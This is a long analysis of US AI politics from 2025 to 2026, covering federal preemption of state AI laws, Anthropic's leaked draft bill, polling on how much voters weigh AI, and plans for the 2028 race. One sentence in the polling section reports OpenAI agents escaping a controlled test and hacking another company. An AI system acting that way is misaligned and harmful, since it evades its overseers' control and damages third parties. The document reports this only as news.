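The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025 offered the states no federal protections in return. Its backers had put it in a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against it on 1 July, which is good evidence that Republicans as well as Democrats will defend state laws. The vote is weaker evidence that Republicans would impose duties on AI companies against their own president's wishes, which the 2027 plan may require.

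Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, then tried, also without success, to put preemption into the defence bill late in 2025. *Deciding our AI Future* (2025), an American Thinker article from the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the idea, complained that the public could not see the text. The institute's poll with YouGov found that 43% of Trump supporters opposed using the defence bill this way and 25% supported it. The article calls the opposition "overwhelming", which is an exaggeration for this group because about a third had no clear view.

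On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot itself repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued at the time. National Law Review reported that by May the task force existed but the Commerce Department's work had stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override state laws that conflict with them.

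The administration has had some success without winning in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued but before any judge ruled. The Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House letter. Other factors may have contributed in both states, but a threatened lawsuit or a hostile letter can clearly influence a legislature.

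Several proposals for Congress followed in 2026. The White House framework of 20 March recommended that states should not regulate AI development, though they could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide where data centres go, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). On 18 March Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft of her TRUMP America AI Act, which would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. Public First Action had praised the bill in an advertisement in February. It may not have seen the final draft, which would override the kind of state law the group promises in its memo to protect.

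In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold few companies reach.

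After the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill. An outline dated 19 November replaces the preemption clause with a minimum standard that states can exceed, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version is much closer to what Public First Action wants, but the bill may lose Obernolte, its best-known Republican supporter, when it will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate.

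### The bill Anthropic circulated

While Public First Action was campaigning to protect state laws, its funder Anthropic was showing some congressional offices a draft bill that would override several of them. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026.

The draft would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would examine the companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable, imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. That danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

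Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to halt a model, and no other federal agency could halt one independently. The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The state in the example would lose its 72-hour deadline.

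AI safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Hashim feared that passing it would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent stronger rules later. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also objected to the timing. He argued that Anthropic was offering Republicans, who controlled Congress until January, a last chance to override important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

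Charlie Bullock, whose comments thezvi quotes, was kinder to the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic for proposing one, which other frontier developers had not done. The draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. Its main weaknesses were in emergency shutdowns and in the government's power to write detailed rules, and Bullock noted that a president hostile to a particular AI company could most easily abuse those two powers. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after its clashes with the administration in February and June. That worry explains the court order better than it explains the preemption clause, since state disclosure rules give a president no power.

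Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had always accepted preemption only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard" and wanted it to be narrow. He pointed to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal rules already override state ones. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and making sure companies can shut their models down. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) responded that the federal standard on offer was not very strong, which would mean the draft did not meet Cimino's own condition for preemption.

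### What Amodei asks of Congress

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive asked for a good deal more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers built on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them in detail:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release.
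- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
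- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability until their safety measures had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures.

Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he opposes letting companies use compliance with an AI law as a defence against lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas".

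The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions. In October, Cimino had named public disclosure of testing and incident reporting as areas where a common federal standard made sense. If those are still Anthropic's exceptions, Amodei's proposed floor could override the 72-hour deadline, as the leaked draft would have. The essay leaves open this question, which a revised bill would settle.

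The proposals drew criticism for doing too little. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about the floor but doubted that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop a reluctant company from gaming them. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Some Democrats may therefore find even Amodei's version too weak, so it is risky to count on the votes of all 56 Democratic senators.

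Public First Action agrees with both Anthropic documents that frontier developers should disclose more and, like Amodei, supports chip export controls. Its memo's position on state laws conflicts with the October draft but is close to that of the November essay. The essay also proposes powers, such as blocking a training run, that do not appear in the published account of the memo.

The October disagreement is some evidence that Anthropic does not dictate the group's positions. But the two may agree more than the memo suggests. Carson has called preemption a natural part of a comprehensive federal approach, which is nearly what Cimino said. Both seem willing to give up some state powers in return for the right concessions, but neither has said publicly what those would be.

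### The case for one national standard

A company usually trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the other 49, whose voters did not elect its legislators. The White House framework says AI development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. Those are federal matters, and a state legislature lacks both the information and the authority to weigh them.

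State rules can also contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. At a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Schruers argued that large companies can hire lawyers to deal with this, but small ones may have to leave some states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

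Supporters of a national standard say it would still leave people protected. Chilson (2026) argues in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that the White House framework would keep general state laws against fraud and other harms. The framework would stop states from creating new duties that hold developers liable for other people's crimes. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, fears that such duties lead enforcers to pursue whoever has the most money instead of the person who did the harm.

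The opponents' best argument may be that if Public First Action insists on a federal floor and cannot find four Republican senators, people in states with no AI law could be left without one. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* draws a parallel with privacy. Congress has failed for years to pass a general privacy law, in part because it cannot settle whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws, and people in states with no privacy law have had to do without.

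Some of these arguments are weaker when applied to frontier safety. Start-ups do not train models above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so a state law with the same threshold does not burden them. Different reporting deadlines do not conflict, since a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the $600 billion figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The figure also covers all state AI laws, including many unrelated to frontier models.

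Defenders of the states add that Congress is too slow. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the bill the White House opposed, told Schruers at the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". States can try different rules, which Congress can then copy. Butler, another panelist, thought a federal law could provide the consistency companies want if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to complain about state laws, and the ordinary rules for conflicts between state and federal law could resolve any that remained.

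Opponents of broad preemption disagree about which issues to leave to the states. Fiefia would leave them child safety, deepfakes and fraud, and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks. Mowshowitz would do nearly the reverse, accepting federal preemption on deepfakes or child safety but not on frontier models. The argument for Fiefia's division is that a disaster caused by AI would not stop at a state border, while Mowshowitz's avoids relying on a single regulator where a mistake would do the most harm. If Republicans offer a partial deal, Public First Action will have to choose between these views, and the principle of "preserving states' rights" is too general to settle the choice.

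### What to watch for in 2027

The first test comes before the new Congress meets. If a preemption clause gets into a law during the last weeks of the old one, Public First Action will spend 2027 trying to repeal it. After that, the useful signs are fairly specific:

- Trahan publishes the full text of the new FRONTIER Act, and the floor covers incident reports and audits.
- Obernolte or another prominent Republican supports it.
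- At least four Republican senators back a Senate version with the floor intact.
- The White House says what it would sign.

A bill with 50 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans would attract attention but show little progress. The House could pass it in the spring and the Senate could then take no action. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has a Republican among its three co-chairs and more than two dozen members, is a more likely source of votes. One test of Public First Action's $15 million project for Republicans should be whether any of the people it praised sponsor the bill. A court ruling for the Justice Department's task force would also be a setback, because states could lose laws while Congress was still debating.

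A federal law that leaves state rules standing would give the group its strongest possible evidence in 2028 that it can get results. It would also make the campaign harder. Trump would have either signed the law or had his veto overridden with votes from his own party, and either would weaken the contrast Democrats hope to draw with Republicans. Donors might think the job is done. The group would also have to persuade voters to care about enforcement, since the next president will appoint the officials who carry out the law.

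Failing to pass a federal law could do more than passing one to make AI an issue in 2028, depending on who was to blame. If Senate Republicans blocked a popular bill or Trump vetoed it, campaigners could name who stopped it. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Democratic strategists already see AI as an issue that separates them from Trump. Some in Congress may come to prefer that fight to a compromise. Public First Action has less to gain from the fight because it also supports Republicans, who would be harder to defend after a party-line vote. If Democrats failed to agree among themselves, neither party could clearly blame the other.

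The worst result for the plan would be a weak federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. Congress could say it had dealt with AI, while governors, attorneys general and state legislators would have much less power over AI companies, so half of the offices on the memo's list would matter far less to the group's cause.

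## Making AI an issue that decides votes

Most Americans already agree with Public First Action that AI needs more rules. In early October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majority support among Republicans (61%) as well as Democrats (74%). But voters can hold this view and still choose a candidate for other reasons. In the midterms, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans, according to exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

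A campaign can try to change what voters think of AI, how much weight they give it when they vote (its salience), or whom they trust to handle it. Public First Action needs to raise AI's salience but has little need to change what voters think of it.

Public First Action also needs voters to trust one candidate more than the other on AI, including in primaries, where both belong to the same party. Because the group supports both Republicans and Democrats, it gains little if voters come to trust one party on the issue. If both candidates promise safeguards, or voters don't know what either has promised, AI cannot decide the race, however much people care about it.

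Americans have not settled on which party they trust on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that in October, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Democrats led by nine points in that poll. A month earlier, Republicans had led by two points in a New York Times/Siena poll, which was within the margin of error, according to World Journal's *紐時民調*.

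### Voters gave AI more weight without changing their minds much

Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest rise of any issue Navigator tracked that year.

Opinion moved much less. The share wanting more regulation grew by six points between December and October. In October, 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. AI even became more popular in Navigator's polling, moving from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in October, while the number who called it a priority kept rising.

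The most likely cause of the rise is the news. Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and 69% of Americans said they had followed that story, according to another Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Political advertising also picks up in the autumn of an election year, so the timing alone doesn't rule out that campaigns contributed. But it would be hard for advertising to reach as many people as those stories did.

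### How many voters care depends on how pollsters ask

The most quoted figure comes from NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported. The national sample was expected to exceed 75,000 voters, interviewed at polling places, by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). With a sample that large, sampling error is a smaller worry than how the poll asked about AI. The question covers two subjects at once, and voters who called AI a major factor could say the same of five other issues.

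For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center asked registered voters about 16 issues one at a time. 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh, just behind gun policy. AI ranks even lower when pollsters make people choose between issues. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Blue Rose Research ranked 40 issues using maxdiff, a method that makes people compare issues with one another. AI came 30th, though it was rising faster than any other issue.

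| Poll | People and date | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters, November 2026 | How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote? | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew | Registered voters, published 8 October 2026 | How important is each of these issues to your vote? | 44% very important, 11th of 16 |
| Navigator | Americans, 1–5 October 2026 | Which five issues should the president and Congress focus on? | 21% |
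| Blue Rose | Americans, March 2026 | Which issue is most important today? | 30th of 40 |
| CNN exit poll | Midterm voters, November 2026 | What is your top concern? | No figure reported |

*The questions are paraphrased.*

The CNN poll probably didn't offer AI as an answer, since the shares for the six answers The Blaze listed (the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime) add up to exactly 100%. The poll still shows how much competition AI would face from other issues, as 71% chose the economy or democracy.

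Public First Action can truthfully say that AI was a major factor for most midterm voters, and Leading the Future that it came eleventh. Navigator's 21% is the most useful figure for planning because respondents could choose only five issues. Questions that don't make respondents choose between issues are the least useful. For example, Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but few people would say that a candidate should have no plan.

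Wording also changes how hostile the public seems. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, an online survey of 1,277 adults that ended on the 20th, only 39% said AI was having a negative impact and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or did not answer. The polls covered different people and only the NBC question was about the future, so the results do not contradict each other. Many Americans evidently have no firm view, and the industry could still win some of them over.

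### Why a 65 to 33 lead does not show that AI moved votes

Among midterm voters who rated AI important, Democrats led Republicans by 65 to 33. This lead does not by itself show that AI won votes for Democrats, though several people with a stake in the issue said something close to that after the election. Carson told Politico that a Republican senator's defeat in South Carolina showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

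The same lead can appear even if AI changes no votes. Pew found that 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. If 540 of 1,000 voters have settled on the Democrat and 460 on the Republican for reasons unrelated to AI, then at Pew's rates about 292 of the Democratic voters and 156 of the Republican ones will call AI very important. Democrats would then have 65% of the voters who call AI very important, because their supporters are more likely to give that answer.

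Pew's figures for other issues produce similar results. If the two parties had equal support, Democrats would lead 61 to 39 both among voters who called AI very important and among those who said the same of health care. Republicans would lead 63 to 37 among those who called violent crime very important. These splits mostly reflect what each party's supporters care about, or have learned to say they care about.

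Voters' party loyalty can also shape their concern about AI. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, and found that voters more often adopted the policy views of politicians they already liked than switched politicians over policy. President Trump has promoted AI loudly, and 62% of midterm voters disapproved of him in CNN's exit poll, so some of them may have turned against AI because of him. This would fit a Politico poll of more than 2,000 people, in which opinions of data centres swung noticeably when pollsters linked them to the president, according to E&E News.

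AI may still have changed some votes. Exit pollsters interview each voter once, after they have voted, so they cannot identify people who would otherwise have voted differently. To find them, researchers would need to interview the same voters repeatedly or run an experiment that randomly varies what voters hear about AI.

The strongest circumstantial case is Ohio, where Sherrod Brown called the incumbent Republican senator "the face of data centers" and won by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. But Democrats won in unexpected places across the country that night, and Brown was a former senator well known to Ohio voters.

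### Electricity bills, jobs, children and loss of control

The NBC question did not distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from those afraid that advanced AI will escape human control. Public First Action's proposals would do much more to address the fear of losing control of AI than the anger about bills.

Data centres have produced the clearest political results. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ by a few because trackers define the measures differently. According to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), Ballotpedia found at least 50 measures for all of 2026, and 46 of the 47 already decided had gone in favour of limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people,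 where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

In the ten states covered by The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), cities and towns held the votes on data centres, and many of the measures were milder than a ban. The most common measure in the Midwest capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others paused approvals for 180 days or gave residents a say. Some places banned data centres outright, including Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio, where the bans won about three-quarters of the vote. The article's headline wrongly describes all ten states as voting to ban data centres.

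The winning margins are a poor guide to national opinion because the votes took place where opponents had already organised. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). National polls are better evidence, and they show that opinion on data centres, unlike opinion on regulation, changed sharply. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% by the following September.

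People's worries about data centres are mostly local. In Boudreau's report, the top worry was energy use and higher utility costs (44%), followed by water (38%). Secrecy and residents' lack of a say ranked lower (24%). Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that support depended most on whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better place to live.

#### Does the anger carry over?

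The CBS exit poll gives some reason to think so. Voters who believed AI did more harm than good opposed data centres in their communities, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to them. This is a correlation, and causation could run either way, since people who resent a data centre being built nearby may come to dislike AI. Election debate also widened during the year. In March, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) described the opposition as local and arguments about AI replacing or manipulating people as having little political force. By November, the debate had expanded to cover inequality and dangers to society, NDTV Profit reported.

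Anger about data centers may not build support for AI safety rules, because those rules would not fix what people are angry about. A federal law on incident reports, for example, would not lower electricity bills. A company could also build its own power station, use less water and reduce noise, then train the same model with no safety tests. Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies would generate their own electricity, had 56% support and 14% opposition in a Rainey Center poll. If companies kept such a promise, much of the anger could subside without any new rule on frontier models.

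The most promising argument for a campaign that links concerns about data centres and dangerous models is probably that AI companies make decisions that affect the public without consulting it. This applies both to data centres approved in secret and to dangerous models tested only by their makers. The argument would be awkward for Public First Action, because its largest known donor needs many data centres.

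#### The other worries

Job loss is among voters' most common worries about AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said the same of illegal immigration. Public First Action asks candidates about AI's effects on work, but the measures it is best known for, such as transparency and export controls on chips, would not stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

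Child safety fits Public First Action's programme better. In a July 2026 survey of competitive congressional districts, the messages about AI that worried respondents most were about harm to children and rising prices, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). The group already includes child protection in its candidate questionnaire, and politicians in both parties talk about it.

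Losing control of advanced systems is the public worry that a law on frontier developers would most directly address. In an AP-NORC poll described in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. But pollsters have not shown how many people would rank this worry above others. Navigator's largest category of concern, chosen by 44% as one of their top two, combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so people worried only about scams would have chosen it too.

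On this evidence, child safety is the safest subject for advertising, but a candidate who wins on it may not have won support for auditing frontier developers. A campaign about loss of control would carry a greater risk of losing, but a win would give the candidate a clearer mandate for such audits.

### Why AI money often pays for advertisements about something else

Much of the advertising AI donors paid for in 2026 did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Think Big committee, for example, ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores over his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs had likewise rarely mentioned cryptocurrency in their 2024 advertisements.

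This makes sense for a committee that mainly wants its candidate to win. Its consultants look for the message that will win the most votes. In October, 61% of Americans put inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues, nearly three times as many as chose AI. Leading the Future has another reason to keep quiet about AI. In competitive districts, 23% of people viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably, so an advertisement that revealed its purpose might help the other side.

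The method can still influence policy. Politicians know who paid for the advertisements even if voters do not, and the next legislator who considers an AI bill will remember what happened to the last one who did. Leading the Future can get what it wants from frightened legislators without the public noticing.

To make AI regulation an issue in 2028, as its memo proposes, Public First Action cannot rely on advertisements about other subjects. An advertisement about immigration or grocery prices may help elect a supporter of AI safeguards, but it does not inform voters about AI or make the issue more important to them. The winner then has no mandate on AI and less reason to put political effort into it. The group also cannot show other politicians that supporting safeguards wins votes, because the advertisement did not mention them.

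Anthropic's gifts are reserved for education and policy work, and this restriction happens to steer the group toward more useful spending. That money is better suited to making people care about AI than the super PACs' money, which can be spent on whatever subject polls well.

### How much advertising persuades, and for how long

Campaign advertising in general elections seems to change few votes, and its effects fade quickly. In one of the best tests, Texas Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign let researchers randomize when and how heavily it advertised in different media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) tracked the results with about 1,000 phone interviews a day. About $2 million worth of advertisements raised support for Perry substantially, but most of the effect was gone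 within about a week.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of them on mail, phone calls and door-knocking, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded voters at first, but the effect faded. Persuasion was more successful in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply go by party.

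*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) is more encouraging. It compares counties and finds that television advertising has much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. People who know little about the candidates have more to learn from an advertisement. The study was not an experiment, but the pattern agrees with Kalla and Broockman's finding on primaries.

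All three studies measured support for candidates, whereas Public First Action also wants to change how much people care about an issue. The classic evidence on this is *News That Matters* (1987), in which Iyengar and Kinder showed people television newscasts they had edited to include extra stories on one problem. Viewers came to rate that problem as more important. The rise in concern about AI during the autumn of 2026 fits this finding. The finding also suggests that hearings, lawsuits and votes in Congress, which get free news coverage, could do more in 2027 to make voters care about AI than advertisements whose effect will have worn off long before the election.

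The data centre measures are a warning against relying on money. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a group quoted by Capital B, and lost almost everywhere. The group opposes data centres, so it is not a neutral source. But even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, advertising failed badly in a type of contest where it usually has a better chance.

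Tests of AI messages have mostly measured people's immediate reactions. Navigator's July survey found that 65% of people in competitive districts agreed that AI chief executives were part of a "corrupt elite" who used their money to manipulate politics. The result shows which words people like, but not whether hearing them would change anyone's vote or whether anyone would remember them in a month.

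Public First Action could test fairly cheaply in 2027 whether advertisements about AI have a lasting effect on voters. It could pair similar media markets, pick one from each pair at random to receive the advertisements, and interview the same voters in both markets before the campaign, a week after it and two months later. Interviewers would ask them to rank AI against other issues and to choose between two candidates who differ on it. If the effect had disappeared after two months, the group would know to save its money for the last weeks before each primary.

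### How the task could fail

AI could matter less to voters by November 2028. Abortion and gun policy were considerably less central to Democratic voters in 2026 than in 2022, according to Pew, although neither dispute had been settled. AI has one advantage over those issues because companies keep releasing new models, which give people new reasons to worry. But people can also get used to a technology. Navigator found that 56% of Americans were using AI every week, up seven points since December, and that frequent users were more hopeful than anxious.

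Other issues may crowd out AI even if voters stay concerned about it. A presidential race brings two well-known candidates and months of argument about the economy, and AI could become part of that argument. Voters would hear about electricity prices and layoffs as part of the cost of living, and would choose the candidate who seemed better on that. AI would then influence the election without helping anyone who wants frontier models tested.

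If Public First Action persuades every serious candidate in a race to support safeguards, voters also cannot use AI to choose between them. That would advance the group's goals but leave it with little to advertise about. The risk is that candidates adopt the language of safeguards without supporting the policy, which voters would find hard to detect without an independent record of each candidate's commitments.

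Voters might also turn against all AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation is fairly good so far. It came 15th in a May 2026 ranking of corporate reputations, with almost no gap between the parties, while OpenAI came 68th, according to Axios (2026). But Anthropic has not yet been an issue in a national campaign. In October, 83% of Americans did not know who Dario Amodei was, and those with an opinion of him were twice as likely to dislike him as to like him.

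The complaint that a corrupt elite buys influence with AI profits applies about as easily to Anthropic's gifts as to Leading the Future's. A rival would only need to cite the $40 million in an advertisement. As people care more about AI, more of them will want to know who is paying for the advertisements, and many of Public First Action's donors are still anonymous.

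## Entering the presidential race in both parties

A president can change much of federal AI policy without Congress. Executive orders, appointments and export licences do not need the 60 Senate votes that a bill does, so a sympathetic president could give Public First Action part of what it wants even if its 2027 bill fails. A president who opposed the group's goals could use the same powers to weaken a law that had passed.

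### What a president controls

An executive order takes effect quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Trump broke with Joe Biden's AI safety policies within days of returning to office. Jones (2025) wrote in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda* that companies might face another reversal if Democrats won in 2028. A new president could revoke Trump's order against state AI laws on the first day in office and close the task force that challenges those laws.

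The president also chooses who runs the agencies. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and even under a strict law its officials would decide which sales to approve. This discretion was an issue among possible candidates by December 2026. At a hearing, senators questioned Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, about the smuggling of its chips into China. Two possible Democratic candidates, Raphael Warnock and Ruben Gallego, used the hearing to attack the company's ties to the administration and its priorities, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026).

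The government is also a large customer. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for federal contracts to go only to developers whose systems are "objective". The Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk showed how much the government can harm a single company. Another president could require safety tests for every model the government buys.

Presidents can also press companies to make voluntary promises. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

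A president can influence a bill without vetoing it, because members of Congress often drop a clause that they expect to provoke a veto. But a president cannot bind a successor, and creating lasting duties for every frontier developer requires a law.

The value of a commitment in a primary therefore depends on how specific it is. A candidate who says "I support strong AI safeguards" hasn't committed to any particular action. The candidate could instead promise to revoke the order against state laws within a week of taking office, and to veto any bill that stops states from requiring incident reports. Anyone could check by the end of January 2029 whether the first promise had been kept, and Congress would know in advance to expect a veto if it passed such a bill. A candidate in a crowded primary has more reason to make such promises than a nominee who already has the party's support.

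A presidential version of the group's candidate questionnaire would have to cover powers that only a president has. It should probably avoid technical thresholds, since a figure that a candidate accepts in 2027 may be obsolete by 2029.

### The calendar from 2027 to the election

| Date | Event | What an outside group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Candidates prepare campaigns and hire advisers | Send questionnaires, brief advisers, ask for pledges |
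| June–July 2027 | First Democratic debates | Suggest questions, publish candidates' records |
| 22 January 2028 | South Carolina Democratic primary | Advertise and hold local events |
| 1–29 February 2028 | Democrats vote in Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia | The same, with a week or so between states |
| March 2028 | Other states may vote from 7 March; last Democratic debate | Concentrate on a few states |
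| Summer 2028 | Party conventions | Propose wording for the platforms |
| 7 November 2028 | General election | Advertise, or stay out |
| November 2028–January 2029 | The winner prepares to take office | Suggest appointees and draft orders |

The early dates come from *Early Window States* (2026) by the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party nationally. DNC members approved the list on 15 August (DNC, 2026). DemRulz's *DNC RBC Adopts Early Primary Framework* gives 7 March as the start of the regular voting period.

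Republicans will probably start in Iowa, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Democrats' 2028 presidential calendar set* (2026), so a group working in both parties may need staff in two sets of early states. It will also need different messages, because Black voters can make up more than half of the Democratic primary electorate in South Carolina, while Latino voters and union members matter more in Nevada. A union member there may care more about losing work to AI than about incident reports.

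The effects of advertising fade quickly, so money for it is better saved for the weeks before each vote. Questionnaires and briefings cost little and are best done in early 2027, before candidates settle on their positions.

Party platforms come late in the race and do not bind the nominee, but they can be used to justify later decisions. When the DNC announced new limits on outside money in November 2026, it justified them partly by citing its 2024 platform. Campaigners could cite a sentence on AI in the 2028 platforms in the same way in 2029.

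### The Democrats' rule against outside money

The Democratic Party's new debate rules are a serious obstacle to Public First Action's plan. To enter the party's 12 planned debates, candidates must sign a pledge not to ask super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups to spend money for them. If such a group advertises for a candidate anyway, the candidate must denounce the advertising, according to Truthout's *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility*. The pledge covers television, radio, digital, billboard and mail advertising. Public First Action and its three super PACs are among the groups whose spending it covers.

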